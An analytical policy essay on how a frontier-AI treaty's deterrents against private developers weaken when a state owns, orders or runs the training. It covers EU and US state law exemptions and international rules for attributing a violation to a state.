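# State-directed AI development and the loss of corporate deterrents in AI treaties

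## Why it matters who builds the AI a treaty restricts

Under a treaty on frontier AI, governments would agree to limit the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the training runs that produce them, which take months of computation on many thousands of specialised chips. Companies carry out nearly all such runs today, and a treaty could make use of what deters them: fines, lost customers, prosecution and reports by their own staff. These deterrents weaken or disappear in state-directed development, which is AI work that a state body does itself, or that a company or anyone else does on a state's instructions, whoever owns the organization.

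Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, and a company in a member state far exceeds the cap. If the company is acting against its government's wishes, that government can fine it, ask a court to stop the training run, and prosecute the executives who approved it. Chip suppliers and customers can stop doing business with the company. Any of several hundred employees can report it to a receptive regulator. Foreign governments can close their markets to the company, but often they only need to give their evidence to its home government, which has its own reasons to act.

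Now the same company does the same training run, with the same engineers and chips, because its government ordered it. The regulator works for that government. The prosecutor would have to charge people for obeying the state, and the order may come with a liability shield, which protects people and companies from penalties for following state orders. An employee who reports the run to the home government tells it nothing new, and one who reports it to a foreign government may be committing a crime. Customers may never hear of the run.

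That leaves the other member states to punish the violation. They can protest, impose sanctions, stop selling chips, or bar the company and its managers from their territory. They can also leave the treaty or start a forbidden training run of their own, but either response gives up what the treaty was meant to achieve.

Real cases will be less clear-cut than these two. A company can fight an order in court and sometimes win, and a government can ignore a violation it never ordered, which is why international law needs rules for deciding whether a violation counts as the company's act or the state's. Still, most of the penalties in the first version work only if the home government wants the treaty kept.

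### How a treaty reaches a company

Only states sign arms control treaties. A company owes the other signatories nothing directly, so each state has to bind its companies through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows the usual arrangement. Each member state promises never to make or hold chemical weapons, and must also make the banned acts crimes for people and companies on its territory. Inspectors from an international organization visit chemical plants to check compliance. A chemist who makes nerve agent in a private workshop therefore faces the police of his own country, and the other member states mostly need to check that those police are doing their job.

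Verification is everything the parties to a treaty do to find out whether the others are keeping their promises. It can include mandatory declarations by states, visits by inspectors, satellite photographs and spying. For AI, one model that people in the industry cite is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In October 2026, Inc. Russia, relaying a report by The Information, described three futures for the control of advanced AI that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had laid out to his staff. In one, an agency modeled on the IAEA would inspect AI systems, carry out audits and track how much computing power and electricity developers use. Such an agency would depend on cooperation between the countries that build leading models, including China.

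A detection channel is a route by which a violation can come to light, such as electricity use, records of chip sales, or an insider (someone working in or for an AI project who could reveal a violation). Who builds the AI affects some channels more than others. A satellite can observe a power station's output whoever owns the data centre next to it, but an insider's willingness to talk depends a great deal on who the employer is and what happens to people who talk.

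Deterrence works through the penalty that a would-be violator expects:

expected penalty = probability of being caught × cost of being caught

In a hypothetical case, a company sees a 40 percent chance of being caught building a forbidden model and would lose $5 billion if caught, so its expected loss is $2 billion (0.4 × $5 billion). On financial grounds alone, it should build the model if it hopes to gain $3 billion from it, but not if it hopes to gain $1 billion.

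The formula shows two ways that state direction can weaken deterrence. Secrecy laws and military guards lower the probability of being caught, and immunity from fines and prosecution reduces the penalty for those who are. Because the two factors multiply, halving both leaves a quarter of the original expected penalty. The gain from breaking the treaty may also change, since a government that fears a rival's army will value a forbidden model differently from a company that wants to sell subscriptions.

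The formula has limits that matter more for states than for companies. Deterrence depends on how likely the violator thinks it is to get caught, which may be far from the true probability, and officials who run a secret project tend to be confident in their own secrecy. Nobody can put a dollar figure on some of the consequences for a state, such as a rival's decision to abandon a treaty. Some can also be much larger than any fine. A state that gets caught may face an arms race, which no company has ever had to weigh as its own loss.

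### Four forms of state-directed development

A state-owned enterprise is a company that a government owns or controls through its shares. It may have customers, a board and a profit target, so it is still under some commercial pressure, but a fine only moves money from one part of the state to another. Recent American proposals would not give the government that control. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported the president's remark in June that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a five percent stake for US sovereign funds. A shareholder with five percent cannot order a training run, but it profits when the company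 does well, which would give the government a small reason to be lenient about a violation.

In a military program, the armed forces or a defence agency run the project themselves, with their own budget and under secrecy rules, and they have no customers to lose. Buying a model from a company is different, though the two are easy to confuse. The Pentagon is using Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but Anthropic trained Claude and would answer for a training run that exceeded the cap. A treaty partner can learn little about who controls the training from military use of a private model, although such use does show how much an army might come to want the next one.

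A nationalized lab is a formerly private AI developer that the state has taken ownership of. The staff, the chips and probably the office stay where they were, but the employees have a new employer with new powers over them. No AI lab has been nationalized in the United States, though some people have called for it. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be left to hold. Ackerman is worried about private owners, but a treaty partner in Beijing would want to know whether the state would be easier to hold to a promise.

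The last form is the compelled firm, a privately owned company that a government forces to do its work by law or by threat. It is the hardest of the four for a foreign government to recognise, because from outside it looks like any other private developer, with shareholders and published accounts. It may also still have something to lose abroad, since it sells products in other countries and those countries can punish it whatever its own government promised. How far that risk would hold a firm back depends partly on what its government can do to it for refusing, and the United States and China both have legal powers to punish refusal.

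There are many arrangements between private development and these four forms. One is soft nationalization, in which the state gains more control over private AI developers without taking ownership, and some elements of it appeared in 2026. In June, according to Inc. Russia, Washington put export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in a model called Fable, and the company closed access to it for a time. In that case the government restrained a lab, as a treaty is meant to do. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. Such a rule would also make it harder for other countries to enforce restrictions, because their regulators can act directly against a data centre on their own territory but not against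 one in Texas.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The leading US labs are private, meaning that the state doesn't own or control them, even if their shares trade on a stock exchange. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in October. Listed companies have more to lose from a scandal because shareholders can sell their shares and sue. No binding treaty limits frontier AI. In October, US oversight of new models relied on voluntary testing before release, while the Trump administration worked on a first framework for supervising the companies.

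More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the forum decides by consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among the arms producers that objected, according to Mother Jones. The meeting ended on 21 November with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The talks covered the use of weapons, not the training of models, so they are weak evidence about how a frontier AI treaty would fare. They do suggest that governments are slow to accept limits on technology they build for their own armies.

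The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to any such treaty, have so far agreed to talk. In May 2026, during Trump's state visit to China, he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported. At their September summit in Washington, they added a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' published texts side by side, and they match almost word for word except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November.

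The channel is more like a crisis hotline than a means of verification. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government accepted any limit on what it or its companies may train. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and the two sides set its next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

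Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to guard together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in those decisions. The Reuters report of the interview, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but quite possibly not the second.

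VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the point. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump spoke on 20 November of "joint guardrails" with Xi, also without details. The November understanding therefore rests on the word of American officials, and a treaty assessor should give it little weight as a constraint. Only soldiers and the officials above them could break a rule about military decisions, so no market or domestic regulator would have enforced it. Enforcement would depend entirely on what each state can see of the other's conduct and do about it.

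Washington already uses one tool of that sort without any agreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Blocking a chip's export keeps it out of a ministry's data centre as well as a company's. But the limits become less effective as China learns to make its own advanced chips. Bessent thinks China is many years behind. Trump, defending the sale of older chips, said China would make its own if America stopped selling.

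Negotiators drafting an AI treaty today would be writing rules for private companies, and would naturally choose penalties that such companies fear. But the companies might not stay private for as long as the treaty lasted. If most of the treaty's deterrence depends on development staying private, a government could remove that deterrence with a single order to a lab. If deterrence comes mainly from foreign intelligence, chip controls and fear of an arms race, such an order would weaken the treaty much less.

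## Which penalties on private developers exempt the state

The European and American laws that now apply to frontier AI developers punish them mainly for failing to publish, report or hand over information. None caps the size of a training run. Almost all exempt some government or security work, but the wording differs, so a state project could be covered by one law and exempt from another.

### European fines

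The European Union's AI Act of 2024 carries the largest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as of July 2026, lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine begins in August 2026. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

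Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity does so (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Recital 24, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that the entity may be public or private (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). A software company that builds a targeting system for a defence ministry therefore gets the same exclusion as the ministry.

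It is less clear whether the clause covers general-purpose models. It mentions only "AI systems", and the Act regulates models in a separate chapter. Roughly, a model is the trained network and a system is the product built around it. The exclusion for scientific research in the same article mentions both systems and models, which suggests that the drafters could have included models in the security clause had they wanted to. On that reading, a developer could not escape Article 101 by showing that an army uses its model. The opposite reading relies on the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to the member states and which the recital cites as a ground for the exclusion. The literal reading seems better, though a court might not accept it for a model that a firm had built solely for a defence ministry.

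*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exception, Article 2(3), contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In 2020, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law covered a British power to make telecoms companies hand data to the security agencies, because the power imposed duties on private companies. By the same reasoning, the Act could still apply to a firm acting under government orders that cite national security. The analysis also warns that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security.

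For a treaty assessor, the security clause in Article 2(3) matters less than whether a model is placed on the Union market. The model rules apply to providers that place models on that market, wherever they are based, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. A lab in Nevada or Hefei that trains a model for its own government and never offers it in Europe therefore has no obligations to the Commission, with or without Article 2(3). The Act also excludes most of the research, testing and development before a release, so it only weakly constrains the training runs that a treaty would cap, even when the developer is private.

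State bodies can also be fined, because the definition of a provider in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* includes a public authority or agency that develops a model and places it on the market. A state-owned enterprise that sells a model in Europe is liable like any other seller, although state immunity may make the fine hard to collect. An agency with no turnover could be fined at most €15 million, a small sum in a defence budget.

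### State laws in America

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a violation costs up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, sets $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same amounts and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the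 Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's. The three laws also apply to developers based elsewhere, because they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Each law requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk", and each excludes from that term any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A company that trains a model for the Pentagon can therefore leave the Pentagon's lawful use of it out of its risk assessments. California added the exclusion in late amendments to its bill, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

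A federal training run that broke an AI treaty could still count as "lawful" and keep the exemption, unless it also broke American law. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. If the AI treaty were of this kind, the run would be lawful at home until Congress passed one.

New York and Illinois also define the developer in a way that leaves out the state. Only a "person" can be a developer, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, whose definition of "person" matches New York's, lists companies, partnerships and similar private forms, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". An Air Force laboratory plainly falls outside this definition. A government-owned corporation is harder to place, because corporations are on the list but the closing words imply that everything on it is nongovernmental. California's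 act does not define "person". New York also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state backs.

A firm acting under state compulsion still counts as a "person" under all three laws, but other clauses loosen its duties. California's act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a federal agency could remove some of the duties by signing a contract with conflicting terms. New York's amended text has no such clause. All three laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security. A developer must describe what it has removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Foreign governments might learn a little from a sudden increase in redactions.

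The US Constitution also bars states from regulating the federal government directly. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state may not single out federal contractors for worse treatment either, and struck down a Washington State law that favoured compensation claims from federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. An AI safety law that treats all developers alike would pass that test, so a contractor challenging it would have to show that it conflicted with federal law or obstructed the contractor's federal work, which is harder to prove.

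The federal government may also try to remove the state laws. California's act yields to any federal law that preempts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order in which President Trump suggested several ways to attack such laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission. The federal government offers little to replace them. Crowell & Moring describe a voluntary regime for frontier models under another executive order, which leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under it. The NSA would also be a likely customer of any secret federal model.

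### Promises without fines

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue or fine a company for breaking it, and it therefore needs no security exemption. The only penalty is embarrassment before the government that asked for the accord, and that penalty disappears if the same government orders the violation.

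The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a member state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes national defence entirely. For other work, the convention applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, while each state chooses how to deal with the rest of the private sector. The convention therefore covers a firm that runs a welfare system for a ministry, but not the same firm's work training a model for the ministry of defence. It has no fines and relies mostly on states reporting to one another.

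An AI treaty that copied this article would exclude military programs, so its other members could not accuse the state of a violation over them.

### Courts, markets and staff

Members of the public cannot sue to collect the penalties in the three state laws, but ordinary civil claims can cost a developer far more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. That is 500 times New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation. But under a federal statute, when a company infringes a copyright for the US government and with its consent, the copyright owner can sue only the United States, in a special court. The same rule applies to infringement by corporations that the government owns or controls. A firm acting under a federal production order can also claim a broader shield from liability.

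Investors can sell their shares after a scandal and sue managers who misled them, but none of the US state laws counts a fall in share value as damage. New York and Illinois do require some disclosure of who owns a lab. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a listed company need only name holders of 50 percent or more. The 5 percent stake for US sovereign funds that Altman reportedly suggested would therefore appear in a private company's filing but not in a listed company's. A government that owned most of a lab would have to be named in either case, if the law still applied to the lab.

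Insurers can raise their prices or refuse to cover a developer that takes forbidden risks. This is no deterrent when a government carries its own losses or promises to cover a firm's. Customers can also leave, which is a serious threat to a company that sells to banks and hospitals abroad, but a defence ministry that ordered the forbidden model will not stop buying because the developer built it.

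Staff have sometimes stopped military work. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. Google could do so because the contract was voluntary. If the state compelled a firm to do such work, staff could still protest or resign, but managers could not lawfully drop it. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers to officials.

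### How much survives each form of state direction

The table covers cases where the government wants the violation and the people who would apply each pressure learn of it. In the rows on American law, "the state" means the US federal government, though a state-owned enterprise may be foreign. The last row lists penalties that no country has yet enacted.

| Pressure | State-owned enterprise | Military program | Nationalized lab | Compelled firm |
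|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fines | Weakened: due on models it sells in Europe, but its owner bears the cost | Gone: it sells nothing in Europe | Weakened: due only while it sells in Europe | Weakened: its commercial models stay covered, a model for the state alone may not |
| California, New York and Illinois penalties | Weakened: two of the laws cover only nongovernmental bodies | Gone: states cannot regulate federal bodies | Gone: the lab is now federal | Weakened: federal activity and some contracts escape |
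| White House accord | Gone: only private companies signed | Gone: it never applied | Gone: the government would supervise itself | Weakened: the promise stands, but the government wants it broken |
| Civil suits | Weakened: immunity may block some claims | Gone: immunity and secrecy stop nearly all claims | Weakened: claims run against the state | Weakened: the order can be a defence |
| Investors | Weakened: only minority owners can sell | Gone: it has none | Gone: the state has replaced them | Weakened: they can sell, but state contracts soften the loss |
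| Insurers | Weakened: the owner can cover losses | Gone: the state carries the risk | Gone: the state carries the risk | Weakened: the state can promise to cover losses |
| Customers | Weakened: state buyers will stay | Gone: it has none | Weakened: foreign buyers can leave, but the state can replace their money | Intact: foreign buyers can leave, and the firm needs them |
| Staff who refuse or resign | Weakened: managers answer to the state | Weakened: civilians can resign, soldiers usually cannot | Weakened: protest is unlikely to move the new owner | Weakened: they can leave, but the firm cannot drop the work |
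| Treaty penalties in domestic law | Weakened: the prosecutor and the company have the same master | Gone: the state would have to punish itself | Gone: the state would have to punish itself | Gone if the order carries a shield, otherwise weakened |

The legal rows are based on public statutes. The market rows are judgments, because no frontier lab has yet been nationalized or forced to break a treaty, and a reader could reasonably change several of the marks. For example, a state-owned enterprise with large sales in Europe might behave much like a private company. The military column is the most certain, because a military program has no sales, shareholders or outside insurer. It has only its staff in common with the companies that today's rules address, and it has more power over its staff than they do.

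Among state-directed developers, a firm compelled to do the work still faces the most deterrents, mostly from foreign regulators and customers. These deterrents depend on them finding out about the violation, and a firm under a secrecy order may hide the work even from its own sales department.

### Whether there is much to lose

State direction arguably removes very little deterrence, because the penalties on companies are already weak. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties. New York's legislators chose to cut the state's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

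The company in the earlier example sees a 40 percent chance of being caught and hopes to gain $3 billion from a forbidden model. New York's largest fine gives it an expected penalty of $1.2 million. If the company has €20 billion in turnover, the EU's largest fine gives an expected penalty of €240 million. Neither is enough to deter it, and both figures overstate the deterrent, because a company that broke a treaty's cap but published every document the laws require might owe no fine at all.

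So the sceptic is right about the fines in force. Lawsuits and lost customers are larger penalties, but they would follow a treaty violation only if it harmed somebody or customers cared about it. An assessor who looked only at December 2026 would conclude that state direction removes little deterrence, because there is little to remove.

A treaty would change that by requiring its members to punish the forbidden training itself, and such laws can be severe. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a court imprison an offender for any term of years. An AI equivalent might threaten executives with prison and let a regulator shut down a data centre or destroy a model. If those measures would cost the company $10 billion, the same 40 percent chance gives an expected penalty of $4 billion, more than the $3 billion it hopes to gain. A government order that shielded the company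 from these penalties would remove the whole $4 billion.

That figure probably overstates the loss. A government that regards its leading lab as a national asset may be slow to close it, even under a treaty, and penalties that nobody expects to face do not deter. The loss is the difference between the penalties a private violator would actually face and those a state project would face. The state project's penalties depend on the exemptions in the implementing law. The American chemical weapons statute has a narrow exemption, letting the government and people it authorizes hold such weapons only until they are destroyed. A law that borrowed California's definitions instead would include their exclusion for lawful federal activity, and an American court could not then punish a federal project for a training run that would send a company's executives to prison.

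## Telling a company's violation from a state's

A treaty partner that discovers a forbidden training run has to work out whether the violation is a company's or a state's, because giving its evidence to the company's home government helps only if that government did not order the run. The legal answer depends on attribution, the finding that an act counts as the act of a state. A state that breaks a treaty through such an act must end the violation and repair the harm, and the states it has injured may suspend some of their own obligations towards it.

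The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in August 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. That December the Assembly commended them to governments, as Bodansky and Crook note in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat the central rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

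International law does not hold a country responsible for everything its citizens and companies do, so an accuser has to show a link to the government. But under Article 3, a state cannot defend an act by arguing that its own law allowed it. A US federal project that went unpunished at home could still put the United States in breach of a treaty.

### Four ways an act becomes the state's

Under Article 4, the acts of any state organ, including ministries, armies, courts and provincial governments, are acts of the state. This holds even if the act is commercial, such as renting a data centre, or the agency has its own accounts and legal personality. A body that in fact works as a state organ counts as one, whatever the government calls it. A military AI program plainly falls under Article 4. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for officials acting in their official capacity even when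 they exceed their powers or disobey orders.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise some governmental authority, but only when they are using it. One of the Commission's examples is a railway company with police powers. Its use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. An AI lab would rarely qualify, since training a model is not a public power in the way that policing is. If a government authorised a lab to license other developers, the lab would qualify, but only for its licensing decisions.

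Most disputes about AI companies would depend on Article 8, which applies when private people or firms act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the treaty. If a ministry orders a model within the treaty's cap on computing power and the firm exceeds the cap on its own initiative, the state is generally not responsible. This is because a state that gives lawful instructions does not take on the risk that the firm will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the training run, it is responsible even if the firm ignored particular instructions.

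The Commission starts from the principle that a company is separate from its shareholders, even when the shareholder is a government. It cites a case from the tribunal that hears claims between Iran and the United States, in which an Iranian state oil company had in effect seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal did attribute a company's act to the state, because the evidence showed that the state had used its ownership or control to obtain a particular result.

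Article 11 applies after the event, when a state acknowledges a private act and adopts it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. This was not an act of Iran at first, but it became one once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue and other Iranian authorities carried out his policy. A president who only congratulated a company on its forbidden model would not have adopted the violation, but a ministry that took over the unfinished training run and continued it probably would have.

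### How much control is enough

International courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington was funding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels but not, in general, for the abuses they committed. Large subsidies and the rebels' high degree of dependence on the United States were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

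In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that standard in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, meaning that it paid and equipped them and also helped plan and supervise their military operations. Under this test nobody has to trace each crime to an order from Belgrade. The Commission plays down the conflict between the two rulings because the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide which laws of war applied to him.

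The International Court of Justice returned to the effective control test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. The court held that the overall control test did not apply and that the killings were not attributable to the Yugoslav state (Cassese, 2007, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*).

Suppose a defence ministry pays for half of a private lab's chips, has two officers on the committee that approves the lab's research plan, and reviews progress every month. The lab then trains a model far above the cap, and no document shows the ministry discussing that run. Under the effective control test, the violation is the lab's alone. Under the overall control test, the ministry's part in planning and supervision could make the violation the state's. However, the tribunal devised that test for armed forces, and a court might refuse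 to apply it to a company. If the ministry had only provided funding, the violation would not be the state's under either test, regardless of the amount.

An assessor should assume effective control, the stricter standard, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Commission's rules leave states free to accept wider responsibility by agreement.

### The duty to prevent

A state can also break its obligations by failing to stop a private violation that is not its own act. In the Commission's example, again an embassy, the host state is not responsible for private people who storm it, but is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes a similar ruling from 2007, in which the court held that Serbia had breached the convention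 by failing to prevent the killing of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, but did not hold it liable for the genocide itself. The court ordered no compensation.

This duty usually requires reasonable effort, not success. In the 1920s, after gunmen on Greek territory killed members of a commission marking the Albanian border, a panel of jurists set out a standard that still works. A state is responsible if it neglects reasonable measures to prevent such a crime and to find, arrest and try the culprits. An AI treaty with a duty of this kind would not automatically put a government at fault for a rogue firm's violation. The government could defend itself by pointing to its laws, its checks on large data centres and its prosecution of the firm. Its defence would be much weaker if it had seen a data centre's electricity use climb and had not investigated.

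An accuser can prove failure to prevent far more easily than a secret order. It needs to show that the run took place, that the government knew or should have known about it, and that the government did too little to prevent it. This lighter finding probably brings a lighter penalty, as it did for Serbia, but it means a government cannot end the matter simply by blaming a company.

### South Korea's undeclared uranium

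In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state body, used lasers to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. They produced 200 milligrams, far too little for a weapon, enriched to about 10 percent on average and up to 77 percent. South Korea had to report the material to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, but did not do so until 23 August 2004. The government said it had learned of the experiments only that June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), South Korea told inspectors that only the institute's president had authorised the work, which involved about 14 scientists.

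The denial may have been true. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says the institute did not tell its ministry until late June 2004, apparently because it thought such a small amount could stay hidden. But South Korea had twice refused the IAEA's requests to visit the institute's laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in during March 2004 but would not let them take environmental samples, and still maintained that the laser program used no nuclear material. Officials might have been covering up the experiments or might have believed what the institute told them, and an inspector could not have told which from their refusals.

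The IAEA did not have to settle the point, because the safeguards agreement obliged the state itself to report the material. It therefore listed the missing reports as failures by the Republic of Korea. Attribution would probably have been simple anyway, since several IAEA diplomats told The Independent that the scientists were government employees at a government-run facility. If so, what their superiors knew would not matter under Articles 4 and 7.

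Ignorance therefore did not excuse the breach, though it may have softened the response. On 26 November 2004 the agency's board expressed "serious concern" and welcomed South Korea's corrective actions, according to the IAEA (2004). It announced no penalty, citing the small quantities, the lack of any sign that the experiments had continued, and South Korea's cooperation.

### Three forbidden training runs

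In each of these hypothetical cases, a developer exceeds a treaty's cap on computing power, and its home government denies any involvement.

A government may own 70 percent of a lab that sells AI services to banks, and the lab's board may approve a prohibited training run. If the lab really operates as a company, it is not an organ under Article 4, and it has no public powers that would bring it under Article 5. Attribution then depends on proof that the government used its shares to obtain the run, such as a letter to the directors. Without that proof, the government is probably at fault only for failing to prevent the run, though as majority owner it will struggle to claim that it did not know. However, a nationalized lab that is funded by a ministry and takes its orders is likely to be an organ, even if the government has kept it registered as a company.

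In the second case, a defence official tells the head of a private contractor over dinner that the ministry would gladly buy a much stronger model and would not ask how the firm trained it. There is no contract. A court would probably see encouragement rather than an instruction, and the ministry does not have control under either test. Buying the finished model would not by itself count as adopting the violation, though it would help to show that the government knew and did nothing. Even with a recording of the whole dinner, the accuser could fail to prove that the training run was the state's act.

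The third firm receives a secret legal order to carry out the run. This is the easiest case to attribute to the state, because the firm is acting on its instructions under Article 8. The firm's private ownership is irrelevant, and nobody has to show how much control the state had over it. But few people have seen the order, and they may face prison for describing it. The government could even announce an investigation of the firm. Until the order leaks, an accusing state can rely on little more than the government's duty to prevent violations.

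### Suing the company instead

A treaty partner that cannot attribute a run to the government can still pursue the lab in the courts of a country where it does business. A state-owned lab that avoided attribution because it was separate from the state may then claim immunity because the state owns it. Both arguments can succeed because the law applies a different test to each. Courts generally avoid trying foreign states, and in the United States the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends that protection in civil cases to companies that a foreign state owns. The main exception is for commercial activity.

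The prosecution of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, tested how far this protection goes. In 2019 American prosecutors charged the bank with helping Iran evade sanctions, alleging that it had secretly moved $20 billion, turned oil revenue into gold and cash, and documented fake food shipments. The bank claimed immunity for more than five years and lost. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the alleged conduct was commercial, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the 1976 act did not cover criminal cases, and told the appeals court to consider whether an older immunity developed by judges protected the bank. The appeals court found in 2024 that it did not, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court let that ruling stand.

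Diplomacy ended the prosecution after the immunity claim had failed. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if Halkbank accepted a compliance review and avoided transactions that benefit Iran. The judge dismissed the charges on 17 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026). The bank paid nothing and admitted nothing, although Turkish officials had earlier proposed paying about $100 million. In a letter to the court, quoted in TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation*, the prosecutor cited "unique and extraordinary" national security and foreign policy interests and mentioned Turkey's diplomatic help in freeing hostages in Gaza.

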